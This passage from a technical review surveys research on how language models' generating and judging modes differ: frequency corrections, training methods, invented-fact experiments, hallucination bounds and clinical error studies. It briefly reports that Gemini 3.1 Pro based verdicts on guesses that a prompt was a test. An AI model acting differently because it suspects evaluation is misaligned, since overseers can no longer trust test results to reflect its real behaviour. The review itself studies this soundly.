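Let p_J(y) be the judge's rating of answer y, p_G(y) the probability that the agent gives y when asked for a right answer, and p_G'(y) the probability that it gives y when asked for a wrong one. Let s(y) be the average probability that the agent picks y from a list that contains y, and s'(y) the average probability that it picks y as a wrong answer when the list doesn't contain y.

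To give y as a right answer, the agent has to draw a list that contains y and then pick y from it. To give y as a wrong answer, it has to draw a list without y and then pick y from everything else. Therefore

p_G(y) = p_J(y) × s(y)

p_G'(y) = (1 − p_J(y)) × s'(y).

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives the theorem:

p_J(y) / (1 − p_J(y)) = (p_G(y) / p_G'(y)) × r(y), where r(y) = s'(y) / s(y).

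The left side is the judge's odds that y is right. The theorem assumes that the agent is never completely certain about an answer, which avoids division by zero. If the agent rarely says "oganesson" in any context, s and s' are both small, but their ratio can still be about 1. The judge's odds are then about p_G / p_G', regardless of how common the word is. Jacob and colleagues made the same comparison, without this derivation, when they prompted for incorrect answers at the start of the consensus game.

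### An example with three answers

Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.8 that A and B are the right answers, and with probability 0.2 that only C is. A is the more common expression, and the agent says it nine times as often as B when it can choose between them.

As judge, the model rates A and B at 0.8 each and C at 0.2. As generator, it gives A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, B with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and C with probability 0.20. When asked for a wrong answer, it gives C if it has drawn the first list, which happens with probability 0.80. Otherwise it chooses between A and B, so their overall probabilities are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

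| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability when asked for a right answer | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Probability when asked for a wrong answer | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Ratio of the two probabilities | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Judge's odds | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |

The generator's raw scores rank C above B, although the judge thinks B is probably right and C is probably wrong. On RankAlign's measure, the correlation between the two modes is about 0.21. Yet the agent is perfectly consistent, since both modes follow from the same beliefs, and the ratios match the judge's odds exactly. A low correlation between raw scores can therefore result simply from how often people use certain words.

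Yes-or-no agreement can mislead in a similar way. The agent answers C 20% of the time, and its judge rejects C at a cutoff of 0.5. So the agent, though fully consistent, rejects one in five of its own answers because it is unsure and sometimes gives its less likely answer. Training it to accept every answer it generates would make its modes less faithful to its beliefs.

### Consistent and wrong

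The theorem doesn't depend on which answers are right. If C is the only right answer, nothing in the table changes. The agent gives a wrong answer 80% of the time, and its judge accepts both wrong answers and rejects the right one, so the judge's false acceptance rate is 1. The corrected scores of the two modes still have a correlation of 1, but their AUROC is 0. Any set of beliefs, including an entrenched myth, gives the same match.

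Real models can show a frequency effect and a shared error on the same question. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW has an engine with the same name. The generator gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and almost none to "Volvo Buses", which never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. The judge accepted this rare answer, rating it 0.98, but it also rated "BMW" at 0.94 and "BMW Group" at 0.98. Correcting for frequency might raise the generator's score for "Volvo Buses", but it wouldn't stop the judge from accepting BMW.

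### Getting a wrong answer on request

The 2026 paper treats r as 1, assuming that the agent's preference for common words is the same whether its answers are right or wrong. The paper concedes that this is hard to check, because r depends on averages over beliefs that nobody can observe.

The assumption often fails if taken literally. Suppose the agent believes that exactly one of 101 candidates is right and has no favourites among the wrong ones. It picks a right answer with certainty but any particular wrong answer only one time in 100, so r is 0.01. Because r is the same for every candidate, it shifts all the log-odds by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking or the correlation. The correction only requires r to be similar across the answers to a question, so r can be far from 1.

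It fails when r differs between answers. If the agent in the example chose evenly between A and B when giving a wrong answer, the ratios would be 7.2 for A and 0.8 for B instead of 4 for both. B would look more likely to be wrong than right, even though the agent's beliefs hadn't changed.

A more practical problem is that language models are bad at giving wrong answers when told to. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) told GPT-3 and similar models to "generate the incorrect answer". The models mostly answered as if asked for the correct one, and larger models did worse at following the instruction.

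Newer models still struggle with a related task. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary version of a question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version between 37% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Size now seems to help, at least for Gemma 3, where the rate fell from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 37% at 27 billion.

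Repeated answers distort p_G', especially because the six open models repeated themselves more often when they were more confident. Suppose a model says "Madrid" with probability 0.9 when asked for the capital and 0.5 when asked for a city that isn't the capital. The ratio is 1.8, which implies odds of less than two to one on an answer that the model may be sure of. Yoon and colleagues also found that models have favourite wrong answers, which is another reason for r to vary. Asking directly for an incorrect answer may work better than inserting "not" into a question, but the 2022 results mean we can't safely assume that.

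### Correcting the scores before any training

The 2026 paper tests two versions of the correction. The first divides by the probability that the model gives the answer when asked for a wrong one, as in the theorem. The second divides by the probability of the answer when no question is given. This is close to what Holtzman and colleagues did, and it doesn't require the model to answer wrongly on purpose.

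The researchers applied both to three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), completing Python functions (HumanEval) and giving examples of categories such as furniture. Each prompt came with a fixed set of right and wrong answers, most of them written by other models or taken from psychology studies. These were the results without any training:

| Generator's score | IFEval: AUROC / correlation | HumanEval: AUROC / correlation | Categories: AUROC / correlation |
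|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.66 / 0.34 | 0.67 / 0.32 |
| Divided by probability without a question | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.22 | 0.78 / 0.50 |
| Divided by probability as a wrong answer | 0.65 / 0.25 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.81 / 0.48 |

(The model was Gemma 2 9B, except on HumanEval, where it was Gemma 4 31B.)

Both corrections made the generator's scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones on every task. Correlation with the judge rose in five of the six cases and fell in the sixth, on HumanEval, even though the scores had improved there too.

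On IFEval's held-out prompts, Gemma 2's judge had an AUROC of 0.78, far above that of the generator's raw scores. After the correction, the generator also reached 0.78, so most of the judge's apparent advantage came from comparing it with raw probabilities. On the other two tasks, the judge remained well ahead of the corrected generator, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.95.

### Training with the corrected scores

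The paper's training method, FLORA (Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment), teaches the generator to follow the judge's ranking, the reverse of RankAlign's main method. It takes two answers to the same prompt that the judge rates clearly differently. If y⁺ is the one with the higher rating and y⁻ the other, the training minimises

−log σ(S(y⁺) − S(y⁻)),

where S is the generator's corrected log-score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is large when the generator prefers y⁻ and close to zero when it already scores y⁺ much higher.

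FLORA also uses correctness labels to train the generator to produce right answers and the judge to give right verdicts. It uses the same labels to drop pairs where the judge's ranking would push a right answer down or a wrong one up.

The table compares the models before training, after training on the labels alone, and after FLORA. All the scores are corrected for frequency, and the FLORA figures come from whichever of its two versions did better on each measure.

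| Task and model | AUROC before | Labels only | FLORA | Correlation before | Labels only | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| IFEval, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanEval, Gemma 4 31B | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Categories, Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
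| Categories, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

FLORA scored up to 0.27 higher in correlation and 0.07 higher in AUROC than the best rival method in each setting. Training without the frequency correction lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.07 and correlation by 0.01 to 0.16. But the right version of the correction varies by task, and choosing it requires an answer key. On IFEval with Gemma 2, the version that uses wrong answers ended at an AUROC of 0.61, well below where the model had started.

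Because FLORA uses labels, it is hard to credit its gains in accuracy to agreement. It beat training on labels alone in five of six settings, so following the judge's ranking seems to help. However, the filter had already removed the pairs on which the judge was known to be wrong. The paper doesn't test FLORA without labels, so it can't show how training on the judge's unfiltered rankings would have affected accuracy.

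The paper's RankAlign baseline comes closest to such a test, since it doesn't train on right answers or verdicts and applies no frequency correction during training. It raised the generator's AUROC in the five settings where the judge started clearly ahead of the corrected generator. In the sixth, IFEval with Gemma 2, the two started level and the generator's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.75. This fits the idea that training the generator to match the judge helps when the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

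One exception is HumanEval with Qwen, where the baseline's generator reached 0.90 although the judge it was copying started at 0.82. Its many small corrections may have averaged out some of the judge's mistakes, or labels may also have helped, since the paper doesn't list the filter among the differences between this baseline and FLORA.

These scores also come from ranking answers that were already on a list. The paper doesn't test whether the trained models give better answers when they write their own, or how many of their own wrong answers the judge accepts.

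## Invented facts: how the amount of training text separates the two modes

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that a model's generating and judging modes need different amounts of text to learn a fact, forget it at different rates and react differently when it changes. These differences arise even though the two modes share weights and have learned from the same text. The study used invented facts because nobody can say how often a model's training text stated a real one, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

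### A cure for a disease that doesn't exist

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts with the help of language models, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine, politics and religion. One is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten sentences stating each fact in different words and trained eight open models on these sentences. The models came from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), each in a small size of 3 to 4 billion parameters and a larger one of 11 to 14 billion.

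The training text contained only statements. After each pass through it, the researchers tested both modes with questions the model had not trained on. As a generator, the model had to name the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari. As a judge, it had to confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure and reject false pairings. The researchers asked each judging question in two forms, once whether the answer was correct and once whether it was incorrect, so replying "True" every time didn't help.

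In all eight models, judging improved before generating. At one stage, a model could recognise the cure far more often than chance but almost never name it. With more training, generating usually caught up, and faster in the larger models. In the smallest Phi-4, a gap between the two remained when training ended. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its text, did not show when this gap appeared or disappeared.

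One likely reason is that a verdict is a choice between two words, while the generator has to build the right name piece by piece from the whole vocabulary. A weak association between Hoibalbali and Axzazari may be enough to judge the answer correctly but not to generate the name.

The false pairings combined an invented name with a real one, for example Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. Davidson and colleagues avoided pairing two invented names because such a claim has no clear truth value. But a judge could reject the malaria claim using information about malaria from its earlier training, and accept the Axzazari claim because both names are unfamiliar. The test is therefore limited evidence of what the judge has learned, since it doesn't show whether the judge would reject a rival invented cure.

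### Forgetting a fact and replacing it

The researchers then trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The generator's accuracy on the invented facts collapsed, while the judge's fell more slowly and levelled off well above it, especially in larger models and those trained longer on the invented facts. A model can therefore lose the ability to state a fact but still recognise it.

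In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the answer in every training sentence and trained the models on the new version. The generators switched to the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one, but the judges accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. It occurs because the new training text never includes a statement that the old answer is wrong, so nothing in the training lowers its rating. Real text often leaves out such corrections too. For example, a company website that lists a new director doesn't usually mention that the last one has left.

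An agreement test would miss the problem because the generator gives the new answer and the judge accepts it. To find that the judge also accepts the old answer, someone would have to propose that answer too.

To look for the same effect in commercial models, the researchers gave GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash false claims about which song held a certain rank in a certain week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. Some claims named a random song from the top ten, and others named a song that had held the same rank a few weeks earlier or later. The odds that a model rejected a claim were about 40% lower for songs from nearby weeks, and the effect was strongest for songs from one week away.

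For GPT 5.4, songs from earlier weeks caused more errors than songs from later ones, as we would expect if the model retains outdated answers. For Gemini 3 Flash, earlier and later songs caused about the same number of errors. A song that reached the rank a week later can't be an outdated answer, so that model may be confusing similar facts.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

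Outsiders can't control what GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 trains on, so Davidson and colleagues chose three topics that people write about to very different extents: the closing value of the S&P 500 share index, the final scores of NBA basketball games and the winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. For each date or game, the model had to produce the figures, accept the true ones and reject false ones. The false index values were off by up to 2% and the false basketball scores by up to ten points, while the false lottery results had two of the five numbers changed.

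The results fit three regimes:

- With very little text about a fact, neither mode works.
- With somewhat more, the judge works but the generator doesn't.
- With plenty, both work.

Older events mostly fell into the first two regimes and recent ones into the last. The change came earlier for topics with more coverage. Lottery numbers did not fully reach the last regime in any year.

The researchers inferred coverage here from the topic and the year rather than measuring it. Results for recent events might also be better because those events came later in training, which would leave less time to forget them. Still, the order matches the experiments with invented facts, where the researchers controlled the amount of training text.

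If this is right, agreement on a factual question partly measures how often the fact appeared in training. The two modes agree on a recent share price because the training data contained enough text about it for both to learn it, and they disagree on an old basketball score because there was enough text for only one of them. But frequent repetition isn't evidence of truth, and a popular misconception may also have appeared often enough for both modes to learn it.

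### Settling an argument about a basketball game

The middle regime has a practical use. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, Alice and Bob remember different results for a 2013 NBA game, and Alice's is the true one. On games from this period, GPT 5.4 produces the right score 50% of the time. As judge, it accepts the true score 80% of the time and rejects a false one 88% of the time. If they ask it about each claim separately, there are four possible outcomes:

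| | Accepts Bob's score (12%) | Rejects Bob's score (88%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts Alice's score (80%) | Both: 9.6% | Alice only: 70.4% |
| Rejects Alice's score (20%) | Bob only: 2.4% | Neither: 17.6% |

The checks support exactly one person in about 73% of cases, and in 97% of those cases that person is Alice. This is much better than asking for the score directly, which supports Alice only half the time.

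The table multiplies the two rates, as Davidson and colleagues do, which assumes that the verdicts on the two scores are independent. They may not be. If the judge accepts Bob's score only in games where it also accepts Alice's, it accepts Alice's alone in 68% of cases and never accepts Bob's alone. If it never accepts both, it accepts Alice's alone in 80% of cases and Bob's alone in 12%. Either way, it favours Alice much more often, but the risk of wrongly favouring Bob could be anything from zero to 12%.

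The 12% also doesn't measure how often the model accepts its own wrong answers, because Bob's score is a random alteration of the true one. GPT 5.4 already assigns a high probability to the wrong scores it produces itself, so it may accept them much more often. The study doesn't report how often it does.

### Smaller models, more reasoning and the habit of saying yes

The 2013 games are a favourable case. The next table gives averages over all three topics and all years for six models, with reasoning effort set to low. Companies usually make the smaller models in a family by distillation, training them to imitate a larger one.

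| Model | Produces the right figures | Accepts true figures | Accepts false figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% |

Davidson and colleagues measure the tendency to say yes as the share of true figures that a model accepts minus the share of false figures that it rejects. In the Gemini family, this difference rises from about zero in the largest model to 14 points in the middle one and 22 in the smallest. In the GPT family, it is already 18 points in the largest model and barely changes with size, and distillation mostly makes the judge less accurate. GPT 5.4 Nano accepts false figures more often than true ones, so its approval is, if anything, evidence that a figure is false.

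The study also reports that distillation widens the gap between judging and generating, from 28 to 39 percentage points in the GPT family. This comparison overstates the judge's advantage, because guessing gets 50% on these yes-or-no questions but almost nothing on a basketball score. Nano has the widest gap, yet its judge is right only 39% of the time, worse than guessing. Measured against guessing, the judge's lead shrinks from 23 points in GPT 5.4 to 13 in Mini and disappears in Nano.

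Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium hardly changed how often any model produced the right figures, but it made the GPT judges more lenient. GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 91% of true figures, up from 71%, and 57% of false ones, up from 46%. Its overall accuracy as a judge rose from 63% to 67%, even though it accepted more false figures. The two larger Gemini models barely changed. Flash Lite accepted fewer figures of both kinds, falling from 44% to 37% of false ones and from 78% to 63% of true ones.

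The two modes also differ in refusals. GPT 5.4 Nano refused most requests to produce figures on the less covered topics, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more often where it tended to be wrong. But no model refused to judge, even on old lottery draws, where it had no basis for a verdict. In two such cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts rested on guesses about the test and so carry no information about the lottery. Its reasoning in one was that statements in prompts like this one often match the real record, and in the other that the numbers were probably made up to test it.

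### Another meaning of the gap

Researchers use the term "generation–verification gap" for more than one quantity. Davidson and colleagues compare the accuracy of the two modes. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure how much filtering the answers by the judge's scores raises accuracy. For a yes-or-no filter, this is the verifier gain described earlier. The two measures can differ widely. If half of the candidates are true, a judge that rejects everything is 50% accurate. By the first measure, that is a 40-point gap over a generator that is right 10% of the time, but filtering with this judge leaves no answers.

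Song and colleagues also divide the gain by the room left for improvement, since a generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. On school maths problems, this relative gain grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining, at least with some ways of asking for the verdict. The smallest models gained nothing. Most models also gained nothing on factual questions, which seems to conflict with the results on invented facts.

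Davidson and colleagues suggest that the training text covered the facts in that test well enough for both modes to have learned them. This could explain the result if most of the facts were either well covered or almost absent, leaving few in the middle regime. A simpler possible explanation is that Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidates. A model might recognise the right cure when it is supplied and still accept whatever wrong cure it generated itself. Neither study separates the two explanations.

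### A theorem about generating and classifying

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a pretrained model's errors in generating answers are tied to errors in classifying answers as valid or invalid. A question about a person's birthday, for example, has E = 364 possible wrong answers and V = 2 valid ones, the correct date and "I don't know". Half of the classifier's test cases come from the training text, which the theorem assumes is free of errors, and the other half are wrong answers picked at random.

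The classifier is just the generator's own probability with a cutoff. It accepts an answer if the generator gives it a probability above 1/E. The theorem is

generator's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − V/E − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often answers above the cutoff occur in the training text and how often the generator produces them. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the probabilities would reduce the training loss.

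For a single question, the proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose the classifier accepts a share s of the possible wrong answers. Each has a probability above 1/E, so the generator gives one of them with a total probability of at least s.
2. Suppose it rejects a share r of the cases from the training text. If δ is small, the generator must also give rejected answers with a probability of about r. The valid ones among them have a probability of at most 1/E each, or V/E in total. The rest, at least r − V/E − δ, has to fall on wrong answers.
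3. Adding these up, the generator is wrong with a probability of at least s + r − V/E − δ. The classifier's error rate is (s + r)/2, which gives the formula.

If the classifier is wrong about birthdays 10% of the time and δ is zero, the generator must be wrong at least 19.5% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues also derive a result for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Let S be the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once, leaving out those answered with "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the generator's error rate is at least

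S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a well-calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms in this bound matter unless the number of training examples is very large. The guaranteed minimum error rate is under 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million.

The once-seen facts matter because their share estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared in the training text, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The training text gives neither mode any information about those unseen facts. This does not mean that models get the once-seen facts wrong.

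The theorem gives a precise sense in which generating is harder than classifying, but it doesn't cover the judging mode, because its classifier never asks the model whether a date is right. The classifier accepts any date to which the generator assigns a probability above 1/364, including wrong ones. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, and the classifier would very probably have accepted them all. The theorem doesn't establish whether a judge that reads the question and the proposed date together would do better or worse.

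### Answers a model recognises but almost never gives

Gekhman and colleagues give the most extreme case of knowledge that the generator can't produce. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models of seven to nine billion parameters. The questions asked for people's spouses, the makers of products, record labels and authors. For 9% of the questions (7.2% by a stricter count), the right answer never came up in the samples, yet a classifier rated it above every wrong answer that did.

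This classifier is a probe, a small program that the researchers trained on labelled answers to read the model's internal activations, so it is also distinct from the judging mode. For the bus, the probe rated "Volvo Buses" at 0.47 and "BMW" at 0.02, while the judge had rated both above 0.9. In all twelve combinations of model and topic, the judge's ratings ranked answers better than the generator's probabilities did, and the probe ranked them better still. So how much a model seems to know depends on how researchers extract the knowledge, even though the weights are the same.

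An agreement test can't detect knowledge of this kind, because the generator never produces the answer for the judge to evaluate. Choosing the sample the probe scored highest gave the right answer 23.7% of the time, slightly better than the 21.2% for the model's ordinary answers. When the researchers added the right answer by hand wherever it was missing, the figure rose to 32.0%.

Larger models have a similar problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't answer ordinary questions about roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first.

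Popularity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. The models also did worse when a question reversed the order in which the text states a fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at a certain club. Reversed questions were no harder than the others when the models could pick from four options.

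Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the newer reasoning models couldn't recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examined why reasoning helps with questions that need no logical steps. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times raised its accuracy on one set of questions from 20.6% to 26.2%, so the extra computation helps by itself. Recalling related facts helped further, but when the model made up some of them, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

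These gains may not contradict the finding that more reasoning effort didn't help with share prices and basketball scores. Calderon and colleagues switched reasoning on and off, while Davidson and colleagues only raised the effort from low to medium. There may also be few related facts that could help a model recall an old basketball score.

### Models that write better than they judge

Other studies find the opposite pattern. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argue that models can produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it. They hypothesize that if a person and a model generate equally well, the person should understand clearly better than the model. A model can fit this description and still be better at judging than at generating, as the image models they tested were.

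West and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with paid volunteers on 13 text datasets. On ten of them, at least one model beat the people at writing an answer but did worse than them at choosing the right one from a list. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the other options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. The writing task was less strict, because many different answers could be acceptable, while the list contained only one correct option.

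Davidson and colleagues reply that these tasks differ in kind from factual recall. But Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, found something similar with trivia questions. GPT-4 answered 88% of them correctly but was right about only 80% of other models' answers. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 79% and 62%. PaLM-2 was slightly better at judging (70%) than at answering (66%). Much of the shortfall came from judging the rambling answers of a weaker model, Vicuna-13b. On well-formed answers, the GPT models judged about as well as they answered.

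More worryingly, the models also accepted wrong answers to questions they had themselves answered correctly. According to the study's counts, GPT-4 accepted 20% of these wrong answers, GPT-3.5 accepted 68% and PaLM-2 accepted 84%. The models had the knowledge they needed to reject these answers and often didn't use it. So a high false acceptance rate can come from a judge that accepts whatever answer it gets, as well as from a false belief that both modes share.

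Later results differ from task to task. In *GuessBench* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash made an acceptable picture of a requested Minecraft building 80% of the time but identified only 40% of such buildings made by others. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that models weren't reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing a good one.

Models are better judges of their own work in mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models checked their own solutions to difficult problems step by step, and they consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right. A judge that approved every step would have had the same score on both, so these models did catch real errors.

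Some models now do part of this checking before they give an answer. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest this earlier checking is why the newer models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers afterwards.

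## Clinical errors: consistent models that repeat more mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig found that, when giving medical advice, models whose answers and judgements agreed more often also repeated more of the errors that medical experts had confirmed. They call this pattern the consistency dilemma. It is the opposite of what we would expect if models mostly rejected their own wrong answers. The result concerns differences between models, and it is less certain than it first appears.

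### Twelve tests of a concept

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. Each test starts with a benchmark question. The model names the one concept that the question depends on, such as Bayes' rule or myocardial infarction. As generator, it then writes something with a requested property, and as judge it says whether the result has that property. The study covers 491 concepts and 3,951 test instances, with twelve tests in three families:

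- In two tests, the model edits a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct, and then solves the new question.
- In four, it answers a question with a sound, faulty or incomplete explanation, and then judges whether the explanation fits that description.
- In six, it lists examples or properties of the concept, some of them deliberately wrong, and then checks its own list.

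Before scoring, the researchers dropped the multiple-choice questions that a model had originally got wrong, so the scores mostly cover material the models know.

The "none of the above" test belongs to the first family. Given "What is 3 + 5?" and the options 8, 9, 10 and 11, a model might change the sum to 3 + 15 and add "None of the above" as a fifth option. It then solves its own question in a separate call and counts as consistent if it picks the new option. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the new option 77% of the time, but GPT-5.2 only about 30%.

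GPT-5.2 may have avoided the new option when that option was correct, or it may have edited the questions badly. If a model changes the sum to 3 + 6, the answer is 9, and a solver that picks 9 counts as inconsistent for answering correctly.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ruled out faulty edits as the cause of the errors in a similar test, reported in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the right option in questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 questions. On those, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 81% to 43%. So models from early 2025 did avoid the option when it was right, although the two reasoning models in the study avoided it least.

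### An explanation with a missing step

Another test matters more for the clinical result. The model has to answer a question correctly but leave a key step out of its explanation, so that an expert reading only the explanation couldn't be sure of the answer. It then judges whether the answer is correct but the reasoning incomplete, and "yes" counts as consistent. A high score therefore means that the model identified the gap, although Mancoridis and Hitzig at one point describe the test as measuring whether a model endorses an under-explained answer. On average, the models answered "yes" 46% of the time, slightly below chance.

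In one case, GPT-5.1 recommended hospital admission for a man with chronic lung disease and a fever, and then agreed that its explanation was incomplete. In another, GPT-5 diagnosed a girl's knee problem without mentioning the revealing X-ray, and then denied that anything was missing.

The example in the study's own prompt shows how this scoring can go wrong. The question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the supposedly incomplete explanation is that only 11 isn't divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig write that one would also have to rule out other divisors, such as 5. But every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3, so the explanation is enough. A judge that correctly called it complete would lose the point, so if such cases are common, the test penalises more capable judges.

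### Mistakes that doctors confirmed

Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) collected the clinical errors for *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* by having language models play both patient and doctor, and having other models look for mistakes in the conversations. In one conversation, the "doctor" proposed an antidepressant to a patient who took ibuprofen. The "doctor" said there were no major interactions, although the combination raises the risk of stomach bleeding.

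A model turned each mistake into a short message from a patient that might trigger the same mistake. Of the 7,010 messages, 3,390 led GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to repeat the mistake. Medical experts reviewed 299 of these and confirmed 215, including a few duplicates. Twelve models then answered the confirmed messages, and a language model judged whether each reply contained the mistake. GPT-5.2 avoided it 53% of the time, GPT-4o 15% and Mistral Large 13%.

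These figures don't measure how often the models give bad advice in general, because they cover only messages on which a leading model had already made mistakes. This selection particularly disadvantages GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The marking also involves fine judgements. For example, a patient with heart disease described chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model agreed that it probably was and listed warning signs that would call for emergency care. The confirmed mistake was treating urgent safety advice as secondary, so the marker had to decide whether a conditional warning was enough.

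### What the regression found

Mancoridis and Hitzig grouped the mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as triage and bleeding risk. A mistake that involved several concepts was split evenly between them. For each pair of a model and a concept, they calculated the share of mistakes that the model repeated, its accuracy on related MedQA questions, and its average consistency across the twelve tests, corrected for chance. They then fitted this equation to 440 pairs:

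log-odds of repeating a mistake = β₀ + β₁ × MedQA accuracy + β₂ × consistency.

A positive β₂ means that, of two models with the same exam accuracy, the more consistent one tends to repeat more mistakes. The estimate was 1.116, so raising consistency by 0.2, about one standard deviation, multiplies the odds of a mistake by e^(0.2 × 1.116), or 1.25. With that increase, a model that repeated 70% of the mistakes would be expected to repeat about 74%.

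The 440 pairs are not independent, because an error-prone model will make mistakes on many concepts, and some concepts are hard for every model. The p-value is below one in a million if the analysis accounts only for pairs that share a concept. It rises to 0.036, still below the usual threshold of 0.05, if the analysis also accounts for pairs that share a model.

The researchers then gave every model its own baseline, so the equation compared concepts only within the same model. The coefficient fell to 0.147, with a p-value of 0.66. Knowing which concepts a model applied most consistently did not help predict where it would make mistakes.

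This doesn't rule out such a link. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, and the measurements are noisy, which tends to hide real associations. Each pair's consistency seems to be based on roughly one yes-or-no outcome per test, and for half of the pairs the clinical score is based on the equivalent of fewer than two mistakes.

### Comparing models and comparing answers

A pattern across models can differ from the pattern within each of them. Suppose two models answer clinical questions and then judge their own answers:

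| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 40% |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 20% | 80% |
| Agreement | 56% | 86% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 86% | 44% |
| Rejected answers that are right | 27% | 14% |

Model B agrees with its own answers more often but is also wrong more often, so choosing the more consistent model would mean choosing the worse one. With either model, though, an accepted answer is more likely to be right than a rejected one. For someone who has already chosen a model, its judgement of an answer is therefore some evidence of whether that answer is right, even if its overall agreement rate is a bad reason to choose it.

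The study is a reason not to treat consistency as a sign of safety when choosing a model, though it isn't a reason to prefer inconsistent models. Counting how often each model repeats the confirmed mistakes is a more direct way to choose. Mancoridis and Hitzig suggest using consistency scores before deployment to flag models that may need human oversight. The scores would be most useful where nobody has collected confirmed mistakes, but it would also be hard to check there whether more consistent models repeat more mistakes.

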